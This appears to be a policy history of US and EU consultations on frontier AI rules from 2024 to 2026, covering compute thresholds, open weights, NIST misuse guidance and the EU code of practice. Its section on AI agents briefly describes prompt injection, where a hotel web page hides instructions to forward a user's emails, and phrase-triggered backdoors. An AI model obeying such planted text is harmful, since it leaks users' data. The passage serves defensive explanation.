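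The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started with money from Open Philanthropy, placed one fellow at BIS. He studied whether export controls could reduce risks from combining AI with biology. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. The Examiner found no evidence that this fellow worked on the threshold or the reporting rule.

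A second investigation, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), used government records to show that Matheny, then at the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from the research centre CSET. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month. He later became known for his part in the chip controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner cautioned that such ties do not prove that donors dictated anyone's views.

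Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023, to spend at Matheny's discretion. The gift came after Alstott's testimony and in the same month as the order, so it is very unlikely to have paid for either. Open Philanthropy had also supported RAND that April, which was early enough to have done so, but a grant to an organisation doesn't show who proposed a particular number.

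### What BIS proposed

BIS first collected the information through a one-off compulsory survey, sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The September 2024 proposal would have made the collection permanent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the proposal as a way to assess defence-relevant capabilities at the frontier of AI.

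The proposed rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, organisations under US law (including their foreign branches, and including universities and research centres), and anyone located in the United States. They would have to notify BIS if they conducted a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or planned to within six months, or if they acquired or built a computing cluster above the speed threshold. BIS took that speed threshold from the order but dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey.

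If the rule had been in force in 2025, a company that decided in March to begin a large run in September would have had to email BIS by 15 April, because that notification covered plans up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct any incomplete answers, and seven days to provide any further clarification. After the run, it would have kept reporting every quarter until it had confirmed seven times in a row that it had nothing new to report. BIS estimated the total burden for all companies at 5,000 hours a year.

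The questions had to cover training activities and their security, ownership and protection of the weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security. According to the Federal Register notice, they "may not be limited to" these topics. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) considered this open-ended power the central feature of the proposal. BIS could change its questions as the technology changed, without writing a new rule.

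BIS based its authority on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information needed to enforce or administer the Act, including through studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. BIS therefore justified the rule on defence grounds, explaining that weapons makers would need advanced models, that unreliable models could cause accidents in military equipment, and that the government had to prepare for enemies using such models. Research about catastrophic risk thus entered the rule as a question about the defence industry, and several commenters worded their requests to fit that framing.

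Critics thought this stretched the Act. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, told BIS that Congress had written the Act for emergencies and that BIS should not use it in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to defence production. BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of an industry, so an indefinite series of reports was new. Bullock conceded that this was new but found nothing in the text against continuous surveys. He also pointed out that Congress had widened "national defense" to include matters such as critical infrastructure. He doubted that anyone would sue, because the most likely challengers were the leading laboratories and none had objected to mandatory reporting in principle.

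### A model just under the line

Developers estimate training computation with a rule of thumb: 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

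6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

This is 10 percent below the threshold, so the developer would not have had to report the run. Training on two trillion more tokens would have brought the total to 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> and required a report.

Fine-tuning makes the count less certain. If the developer spent another 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on fine-tuning, the combined total would also exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. BIS's definition of a training run included both stages, but it didn't say whether a company should add them together or treat them as two runs, each below the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one of the main defences of such thresholds, recommended counting only the large first run. The operations in that run fit the known statistical relation between computation and performance, and companies would not have to recount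 after every adjustment.

Training compute also depends on the model's design, because some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If the model in the example used a tenth of them, the same formula would give 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An outsider therefore can't tell from the parameter count alone whether a model exceeds the threshold.

### What the commenters asked for

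Much of the AI safety field commented on the rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release, submitted *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). Palisade Research, a research group, sent five recommendations. Chaudhry's filing for the Future of Life Institute, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), was the most detailed on test data and hardware. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, focused on people outside the companies in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

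Two advocacy groups endorsed the proposal and suggested refinements: the Center for AI Policy in *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) and Encode Justice in *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. The Center for Data Innovation, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, agreed that the government needed information but rejected the threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) also filed a comment.

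| Commenter | Main technical requests | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Name the hazards for which companies must report test results; refer to draft federal testing guidance; encrypt emails | The order listed the hazards but the draft rule did not; attackers could intercept reports |
| Palisade Research | Forecasts of dangerous capabilities; quarterly staff interviews; notice of major advances within five days | Officials need time to prepare, and capabilities may jump between reports |
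| Future of Life Institute | Raw test data and anonymous profiles of testers; notice of unforeseen behaviour within a week; a chip registry | Averages hide rare results, and testers differ in skill and independence |
| IAPS | A voluntary channel for staff and third parties; reports on request; criteria for sharing information | Quarterly reports might miss rapid breakthroughs, and other bodies could use the information |
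| Center for AI Policy | Keep quarterly reports; use computation as an interim threshold; an encrypted file-sharing platform | BIS would see whether companies test models before release |
| Encode Justice | Extra reports around large runs and releases; threshold reviews twice a year; a clearer test for biological models | Problems can arise between reports, and fixed thresholds become outdated |
| Center for Data Innovation | Thresholds based on performance; adjustments for open-source models | Computation measures risk poorly, and open projects may have no clear owner |

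METR found two drafting problems that were easy to miss. The order and BIS's own preamble listed the results that companies should report, covering biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on real or virtual events, and self-replication, but BIS had left this list out of the rule's text. BIS also asked what companies had done "to improve performance on these red-team tests". On a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, a higher score may mean more danger, so METR proposed writing "improve safety" instead. Like the requests that had succeeded with the 2023 chip rule, these were specific, easy to grant and unlikely to upset anyone.

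METR also suggested benchmarks for BIS's follow-up questionnaire, including multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, 40 hacking challenges, and experiments comparing how people plan a biological attack with and without a model's help. Putting them in the questionnaire rather than the rule itself was sensible because METR expected newer tests to replace some of them.

The institute supported its request for raw data with an example in which 100 biologists test a model and find that on average it makes them 10 percent better at obtaining a weapon. That average could hide the fact that ten testers improved by 20 percent and ten gained nothing. A government worried about a single attack needs to know about the ten who gained most. Chaudhry also suggested that a cluster threshold of 10<sup>19</sup> might be better, since a cluster of that speed would need roughly one quarter of a year,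 rather than 11 days, to finish a reportable run.

Four of the seven wanted some way to get reports outside the quarterly schedule, and three wanted a channel for company employees. This agreement may have made the ideas more persuasive, but only a detail such as the deadline could have linked a final rule to one of the seven. Palisade wanted five days, and the Future of Life Institute wanted a week.

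IAPS wanted BIS to share safety information with other bodies and perhaps act as a clearing house, but section 705 prohibits the disclosure of confidential survey information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defence. Encode Justice pointed out that a test for "primarily" biological training may miss a model whose training data is 40 percent biological, even if it trains on more biological data than a model at 60 percent with a dataset half the size. However, BIS had already moved biological models to a separate survey.

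BIS would have had to choose between companies' requests for fewer reports and researchers' requests for faster ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) saw no justification for quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. By Bullock's account, Anthropic wanted reports twice a year, more time to answer questions, and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security and to limit how it used that information.

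### The case against counting computation

The Center for Data Innovation based its objection on Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, which the AI company Cohere published in July 2024. The objection is that the amount of computation does not reliably indicate danger, because a huge model may be harmless and a smaller one with better data or a better design may be dangerous. Hooker was also listed as an author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, though that paper stated that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim.

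The gap also grows over time. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2023 could be matched in 2026 by one that needed only 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup>, far below the threshold. The halving rate is an assumption, but any steady improvement would eventually have the same effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that there is no clear agreement on how to count operations for different kinds of systems.

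Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these points but reply that compute should serve as a first filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using compute to select models for further scrutiny and some precautionary measures, and using capability tests and risk estimates for other functions. Encode Justice called compute probably the best proxy available but said BIS should replace or modify it as soon as possible.

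The Center for Data Innovation wanted BIS to use performance thresholds instead of compute thresholds, and cited the same draft federal guidance that METR wanted the rule to mention. Performance is clearly the better measure for a model that already exists. But BIS was also asking about planned training runs, and a company could only forecast how those models would perform, as Palisade suggested. The duty to report would then depend on the company's own guess.

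How much the threshold's errors matter depends on what the rule requires of models above it. Under the BIS proposal, the developer of a harmless large model would only have had to do some paperwork, so a crude threshold was tolerable. The same threshold would be much harder to defend if crossing it triggered a licence requirement or a ban. For a reporting rule, missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, because BIS would not learn about one trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just under the threshold.

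Supporters of updating the threshold disagree about whether it should go up or down. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. The know-your-customer proposal of October 2023 gave this reason, but also included a case for raising it if society became better at handling the risks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects the threshold to rise so that it continues to affect only a few frontier systems. BIS leaned the same way when it told small businesses that later updates might limit how many companies had to report. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using capability tests to recalibrate the threshold, which would at least tie a change in either direction to evidence about what models can do.

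### After the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. BIS had not issued a final reporting rule by then, and as far as is publicly known it never did. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal. In October 2024, Bullock had expected BIS to adopt an amended version unless the next administration scrapped it.

Because BIS never issued a final rule, it did not have to answer the comments in writing, and there is no final text to compare with METR's corrections or Palisade's five-day deadline. The revocation left section 705 in place, so BIS could still have used that statute to conduct a survey, but it was no longer instructed to do so. The Center for AI Policy had urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, and a new president would have found such a statute much harder to undo.

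The threshold remained in use after the order ended. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* described 10<sup>26</sup> operations in July 2025 as a standard for additional scrutiny. BIS had used it in January 2025 for its control on model weights, and California used it that September to define frontier models in the law SB 53. In the European Union, Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Act also requires more of developers, including model evaluations. The BIS rule would not have covered the model in the worked example, which took 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, but that figure is nine times the European threshold.

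In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* still placed 10<sup>26</sup> above the frontier and 10<sup>25</sup> at the frontier, but the margin was never large. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens in the example gives 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so one ordinary increase in scale takes a developer from just below the American threshold to well above it. Companies rarely publish their training computation, so outsiders have to estimate which models of 2025 and 2026 have crossed the threshold, but the largest very likely have.

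## 2024 to 2026: requests for information and draft guidance

Like BIS, two other Commerce Department agencies consulted researchers about frontier AI in 2024, but they did so without proposing any rule. The first was the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. Executive Order 14110 had required it to consult the public about powerful open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and to report to the president. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) appeared in the Federal Register on 26 February 2024 and allowed 30 days for comments.

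A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. Once other people have copies of the weights, they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot see what they do with it or take it back. Open weights also have legitimate uses. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to the developer, and academics can study the internals of models they could never afford to train.

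### Marginal risk

NTIA asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and "other types of software systems and information resources". This is a question about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools. If a chatbot explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium only as well as a library book does, its marginal risk is zero, however dangerous the information is.

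In its request, NTIA cited two groups of researchers. Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford argued in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) that policy should rest on marginal risk, of which they saw little evidence so far. Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models expected soon might be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. The two views are compatible in principle, because a very capable model could carry a large marginal risk. They differ mainly on what to do before anyone has measured that risk. Waiting for evidence favours release in the meantime, which cannot be reversed, while caution favours withholding the weights.

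NTIA received 332 comments and published its report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on 30 July. It adopted marginal risk as its standard, in a strict form with three conditions. A risk counted only if:

- it differed in size between open and closed models;
- it was greater than the risk from non-AI technology and from smaller AI models;
- future open models would add it on top of the risk from weights already in circulation.

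NTIA's test is strict. Suppose an untrained person has a 20 percent chance of completing a dangerous task with a search engine, 23 percent with a closed model, 26 percent with the best open model already released, and 27 percent with a new open model. Under the test, only the one point the new model adds over the existing open model counts, not the seven it adds over the search engine or the four over the closed model. This makes sense for a decision about the new model, since withholding it could not prevent the rest of the increase.

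The test's weakness is that small increases can add up over repeated releases. If the government allowed any release that added less than two percentage points, developers could release ten models in a row that each added one. The person's chance would rise from 26 to 36 percent, even though every release passed the test. NTIA saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another one.

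Measurement is also a problem because most research on what models can do uses models that developers have already released, and this provides little evidence about future ones. NTIA acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after the weights were public, when restrictions would no longer help. It found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet, but it expected that future models might. Its mandate covered only large models, and it set the threshold at 10 billion weights, although much smaller open models were already producing sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

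### What NTIA recommended

NTIA compared restricting open weights, monitoring them and simply promoting them, and chose monitoring. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, if appropriate by requiring companies to undergo audits and disclose information. The government would then evaluate the evidence and, if necessary, act on it, for example by restricting access to some models.

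NTIA wanted the government to track, among other things, how long open models take to match a new ability in the best closed models. It expected this to take months or years, so a closed model can serve as an early warning. The warning is useful only if the government can act before open models catch up. For example, if open models take 12 months to gain the ability and a rule takes 18 months to write, the rule will come six months after the open models have it.

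The comments clearly mattered to the report, though NTIA described their influence in very general terms. It wrote that it had based its findings "in large part" on the comments and its other outreach, including two public events. NTIA also reported that commenters generally agreed with using marginal risk, but its own questions had already asked them to compare open weights with closed models and other tools, and it had cited the Stanford work before the docket opened. Researchers are therefore an earlier source for the approach, and the comments probably confirmed a choice NTIA was already inclined to make.

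Policy remained consistent with the advice against restrictions after the change of government. When BIS imposed export controls on model weights in January 2025, it exempted published weights, and the Trump administration went further by promoting open models. It is less clear whether the government carried out the monitoring NTIA wanted. In September 2025 the Commerce Department published tests of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they trailed leading American models in performance and security. These tests resemble that monitoring, but the department was comparing Chinese and American models rather than open and closed ones, and it had its own reasons for doing so.

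### Two drafts on misuse

The second agency was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards and housed the US AI Safety Institute. The institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), first published as a draft in July 2024, covers deliberate misuse, such as using a model to develop a biological weapon or attack computer networks. It gives developers seven objectives, from anticipating misuse before training to reporting publicly on how they manage it. The institute published a second draft after taking comments, so readers can compare the two versions, which was never possible with the BIS reporting rule.

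METR suggested expanding the guidance on capability elicitation. This means working to get the best performance out of a model before concluding that it cannot do something. Suppose a model completes a hacking task on one attempt in ten. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure. An attacker who tries 20 times, and can tell which attempt worked, will succeed with probability

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.88,

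assuming that the attempts are independent. The attacker may also write better prompts, connect the model to other software or fine-tune it. A test that omits all this measures how hard the tester tried as much as what the model can do.

The first draft asked developers to test systems that were "reasonably optimized for performance on the evaluation task". The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft, tells them to "maximize" performance by adjusting prompts, building software around the model, fine-tuning it or using other means. Both drafts ask developers to allow for any remaining gap between their own efforts and an attacker's. The second also adds an appendix on the characteristics of good measurement tasks. The second draft is therefore closer to METR's request, both in the effort it asks for and in naming the methods.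 This doesn't prove that METR caused the change, since elicitation was a common concern among people who test models and others may well have raised it.

Other commenters on the draft wanted different changes. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in GovAI's comment *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, advised against basing deployment decisions on risk thresholds and preferred to speak of thresholds more broadly. Abbate and Lekas, for the Software & Information Industry Association, asked for a marginal risk framework and more attention to companies other than the original developer. MIRI, in *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), accepted the focus on misuse but said later guidance was needed on accidents and on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

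| Request | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| More on elicitation (METR) | Test "reasonably optimized" systems | "Maximize" performance in tests |
| Less reliance on risk thresholds (Schuett and colleagues) | Set an unacceptable level of risk for each threat | Match safeguards to each expected capability |
| Marginal risk (Abbate and Lekas) | Compare the model with other available tools when assessing impact | Apply the whole document to marginal risk |
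| More on other companies (Abbate and Lekas) | A short passage on other parties | A new section on eight groups, from cloud providers to the public |
| Future guidance on accidents and misalignment (MIRI) | Not covered | Accidental harms expressly left out |

The most technically interesting change is that, under the second draft, developers plan safeguards for each capability a model may turn out to have, instead of setting thresholds for risk. The institute defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. A developer can measure whether its model answers hard questions about viruses, but it can hardly measure the probability that somebody will use those answers to start an epidemic. That also depends on how many people want to, what laboratories they have and who might stop them. A risk threshold therefore requires the developer to invent a limit and compare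 it with a risk estimate it does not have. The change is only partial, because developers still have to consider their tolerance for risk and assess risk before release.

The change on marginal risk does not clearly show influence. In the first draft, the institute already told developers to compare a model with other machine learning models and digital tools, and NTIA published its report in the same month. In its *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, also asked the institute to stay consistent with NTIA's report. By January 2025 the institute could have got the idea from a trade association, the Forum or NTIA, which is in the same department.

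In its notice announcing the second draft, NIST described changes "based on the previous round of public comment" but did not link particular changes to particular comments. Organisations with different aims have claimed some of the credit. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, which wanted stricter regulation, welcomed several changes in line with its earlier feedback, including more detail on timelines, in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). Both may be right, since a document with dozens of recommendations can include small concessions to many groups, and the two may also have asked for the same change.

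Safety researchers did not get everything they wanted. The first draft said developers should pursue "only" deployments whose misuse risk they had adequately managed, and otherwise consider modifying, delaying or cancelling the release. The second calls for "appropriate deployment strategies" and, in that passage, mentions modifying or delaying the release but not cancelling it. The first draft also said developers should rely on outside experts for red-teaming, while the second lists independence as one factor to consider when choosing a team. Overall, the second draft has stricter guidance on how to run tests but looser guidance on how to act on the results.

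The institute published the second draft in mid-January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it. The comment period given in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* still ran until 15 March. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024, updated March 2026), a consultancy's account, describes the guidelines as still an active draft in August 2025. As far as is publicly known, NIST has not issued a final version.

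### Ten thousand answers

The new administration soon ran a much larger consultation. On 6 February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked what an AI Action Plan should include. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, published the request on OSTP's behalf. The plan's stated purpose was to strengthen American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies (NITRD, 2025). Researchers who wanted new duties for developers therefore had to argue against the premise of the request.

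The request closed on 15 March, and NITRD counted 10,068 responses. The White House (2025) published them in April, which helped outsiders by letting them see what everyone else had requested. It is less clear how closely officials read them. At ten minutes each, one person would need nearly 1,700 hours, or about 42 working weeks, to read them all, and the plan came out about 18 weeks after the deadline. A team could have read them in that time, perhaps with software to sort them, but a technical appendix would have taken much longer than ten minutes.

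Three proposals that safety researchers had made to the government before 2025 fared differently in the plan, which the White House published in July.

The plan recommended exploring features that check the location of advanced chips, to keep the chips out of countries of concern. The Future of Life Institute had proposed location checks to BIS in 2024, but it was one of several earlier sources. The Chip Security Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, also called for such checks, and officials worried about smuggling had an obvious reason to consider them.

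The plan also assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. This fit NTIA's advice to build technical expertise inside the government, as well as the AI Safety Institute's existing work. The plan presented the testing as a matter of national security, as BIS had done with its reporting rule.

The plan omits the third proposal, regular mandatory reports on large training runs. METR, Palisade Research and others had tried to improve BIS's version of it only months earlier, and the Center for AI Policy had wanted Congress to make it law. The plan's stated purpose probably explains the omission better than any weakness in the comments. The two proposals it kept either assigned work to government staff or supported the administration's existing policy against China, while the third would have imposed an ongoing duty on American companies.

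The comments alone cannot show who persuaded whom. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* found five themes shared by many organisations' responses, including export controls and safety and security. Because so many commenters asked for roughly the same things, almost any plan would have matched some of their requests. The size of the docket also makes it hard to establish that only one commenter made a particular request.

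In April 2025, when NITRD asked for ideas on federal AI research over the next three to five years, it promised also to consider responses already submitted for the Action Plan (NITRD, 2025). A proposal for new safety research that was too detailed for the Action Plan could therefore still reach the officials writing the later document without being resubmitted. A search confined to the Action Plan may miss some of the responses' influence.

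### Securing AI agents

CAISI put out its own request, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), on 8 January 2026. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, for example by browsing websites, running programs or sending messages. The questions were narrower than those of the Action Plan and closer to what security researchers work on. According to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), CAISI wanted help with evaluating risks, assessing vulnerabilities, and developing measurements and technical guidance.

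Agents have some of the same weaknesses as other software, such as faulty login checks. They also have new ones, and CAISI was particularly interested in hijacking and backdoors. An attacker can hijack an agent by placing instructions in something it will read. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare hotel prices, and one of the hotel pages might contain hidden instructions to forward the user's emails. The model receives both the request and the web page as text, and it may follow the hidden instructions. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the model, for example through its training data, and that a particular phrase triggers. Ordinary tests can easily miss it because the tester doesn't know the phrase.

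The comment period closed on 9 March. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposed a standard framework for differential access to advanced AI cyber capabilities, which means giving some users more of a model's abilities than others. A company might let the people who defend a power grid use a model to search for flaws in its software, while the public version refuses such requests. Deciding who qualifies is hard because a defender's request can look identical to an attacker's. The paper also proposed a technical architecture for overseeing agents while they run, intervening when necessary and reporting incidents. In the hotel example, such a system could block the email because comparing prices does not require sending one.

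The industry's contribution was more general. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) said that agents were already finding unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, which helps defenders who can fix them first. It also stressed that agents remained hard to evaluate and that the field was young, and it called for clear and rigorous government guidance. The Forum's members build many of these agents, so they have an interest in voluntary guidance that they can help write. Their admission that evaluation is difficult is still useful to CAISI, because they have a strong incentive to describe their products as well tested.

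Quality Digest, a trade publication, reported that CAISI intended to use the answers for voluntary guidelines and for its own research and evaluations. It is not clear whether the request has led to any guidelines yet. If the answers mainly improve CAISI's tests, their influence may be hard to see, because an evaluator can adopt a better method without publishing where it came from.

### Detail without a duty to reply

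These requests let researchers make technical points without having to show that an agency had legal authority to impose anything. METR could discuss how hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities, and GovAI could question the concept of a risk threshold. Officials could accept such advice easily because companies had less reason to fight it than they would a binding rule. A company that disliked a sentence in NIST AI 800-1 could ignore it.

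Because the guidance is voluntary, the advice may have no effect on the companies it concerns. A developer can read the second draft, run one weak test and release its model without breaking any rule. Voluntary guidance can gain force later if a regulator or a contract refers to it, and METR had sought this when it asked BIS to mention federal testing guidance in the reporting rule. BIS never issued that rule, so the guidance stayed voluntary.

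For the same reason, BIS's legal duty to answer comments on the rule produced no replies. NIST had no such duty, but it revised its text and said that comments had contributed. A researcher with a week to spare in autumn 2024 would have had more visible effect on a text by commenting to NIST, which had no regulatory power, than to BIS.

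## 2024 to 2026: appointed experts as drafters in the EU and California

NIST wrote its own guidance on misuse and let METR and other outsiders suggest changes. In the European Union and California, officials instead appointed outside experts to write the text, and companies, campaigners and other researchers sent their comments to those experts. An appointed researcher does not have to persuade an official to put an idea into the draft, but officials still decide afterwards whether the finished text has any legal force.

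The European text is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which supplements the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It does not specify what makes an evaluation good enough. The Act relies heavily on European standards bodies for such details, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. But standards can take years to write (Soder and Prović, *From Code to Compliance*, 2025), and the duties applied from 2 August 2025. Article 56 therefore provides for a code that developers can follow in the meantime.

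### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had its new AI Office organise the work. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and write the code. One group covered transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three dealt only with systemic risk: how to assess it, which technical safeguards to use, and how companies should govern themselves. The drafters wrote in the opening statement of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that the AI Office had selected them for expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests.

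One of the 13 was Markus Anderljung, first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, which in 2023 called for outside scrutiny of frontier models. Little more than a year later, he was vice-chair of the working group on governance, whose part of the code included outside assessment. Both the paper and the drafts of the code are public. In the nearest American case, RAND staff reportedly gave the White House written drafts, which remain unpublished.

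The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a kick-off meeting on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including model developers, companies that build on their models, rights holders, civil society groups and academics. They could comment at working group meetings or in writing. The opening consultation received 427 submissions, the first draft received 354 and the second received 336.

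The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, and participants had two weeks to comment. The second followed on 19 December, three weeks after that deadline, so the drafters had to review about 17 submissions a day while rewriting the text. They acknowledged concentrating on clarifications and essential details, and warned that they might not yet have addressed passages they left unchanged, so they had not necessarily rejected a request that the second draft did not reflect.

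When the drafters changed something, they usually explained why. Most commitments in the second draft end with a short note on the changes, and in many of these notes the drafters say they are responding to feedback. For example, the first draft would have required a company's safety report to match the one it used for its own internal decisions. Some respondents warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving staff research into systemic risks before it began. The drafters removed the requirement and gave this as a reason. The notes refer to "providers" or "some respondents" and never name an organisation, but they are far more informative than NIST's general remark that it had revised its guidance after public comment.

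Two measures changed substantially along the way.

| Text | Outside testing before release | Risks every signatory must consider |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Independent expert assessment throughout the model's life | Six, including discrimination and automated AI research |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Only for risks that may be new or that the company cannot assess itself | Five; automated research becomes part of losing oversight |
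| Third draft, March 2025 | The normal case, unless the model is safe enough | Four; discrimination becomes optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | Required, with two exemptions | The same four, plus a structured search for others |

### Testing by outsiders

A developer knows its own model best, but it loses money if a bad test result delays the release. An independent tester doesn't have this conflict of interest, but it needs access to a confidential product, and few organisations have the necessary skills.

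The first draft was broad. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) summarised it as calling for independent expert assessments of these models throughout their lifecycle. Another law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice* (2024), mentions the AI Office and third-party evaluators as possible assessors.

Under the second draft, a company needed "qualified external assessors" for a particular risk unless it could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, and it had the expertise and information to assess the risk itself. For example, suppose a new model was much better than existing ones at writing attack software but no better at manipulating people. Its developer would need outsiders to assess the first risk but could assess the second itself if it had competent staff. A company that looked for an assessor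 in good faith and found none could rely on its own tests and explain why.

The drafters called this revision "a direct response to feedback received from multiple stakeholder groups". Some groups had wanted stricter requirements, and others had wanted the measure to be entirely voluntary. Developers argued that there were still too few good evaluators, and feared that the measure would become a system of official approval before release. The drafters addressed the second concern by putting the assessors' findings in a report due only at release, and by letting companies disagree with the findings if they recorded the disagreement. The drafters explained their response unusually well, describing in their note the change, the competing requests and the reasons for the compromise.

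The third draft, in March 2025, called for outside assessment before release unless the company could show that the model was safe enough. techUK (2025), the British technology industry's trade body, described this as a need for companies to use external independent experts. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the final text lets a company go without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the code, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

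Whether this is stricter than the second draft depends on the company. A leading laboratory can now compare its model only with one that has been shown to comply with the code, whereas the second draft allowed comparison with any model on the EU market. But the final text exempts a company that lacks expertise if its model closely resembles an older one, while the second draft required outside assessment in that case. Soder and Prović write that the code requires external evaluation "under specific circumstances", which is a fair description for a minor update to an existing model but not for a new frontier model, where outside testing is the default.

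It is harder to say who brought about the later changes. The new default fits requests from civil society groups and others for mandatory testing before release, and the exemptions fit developers' requests for flexibility, but many participants shared these requests. The third draft also dropped all the performance indicators proposed in the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). One would have measured whether independent researchers got access to a released model within 30 days of asking.

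### Which risks count

The list of systemic risks determines what a company must look for, so a risk missing from it may get little attention however good the tests are. The first draft had six categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

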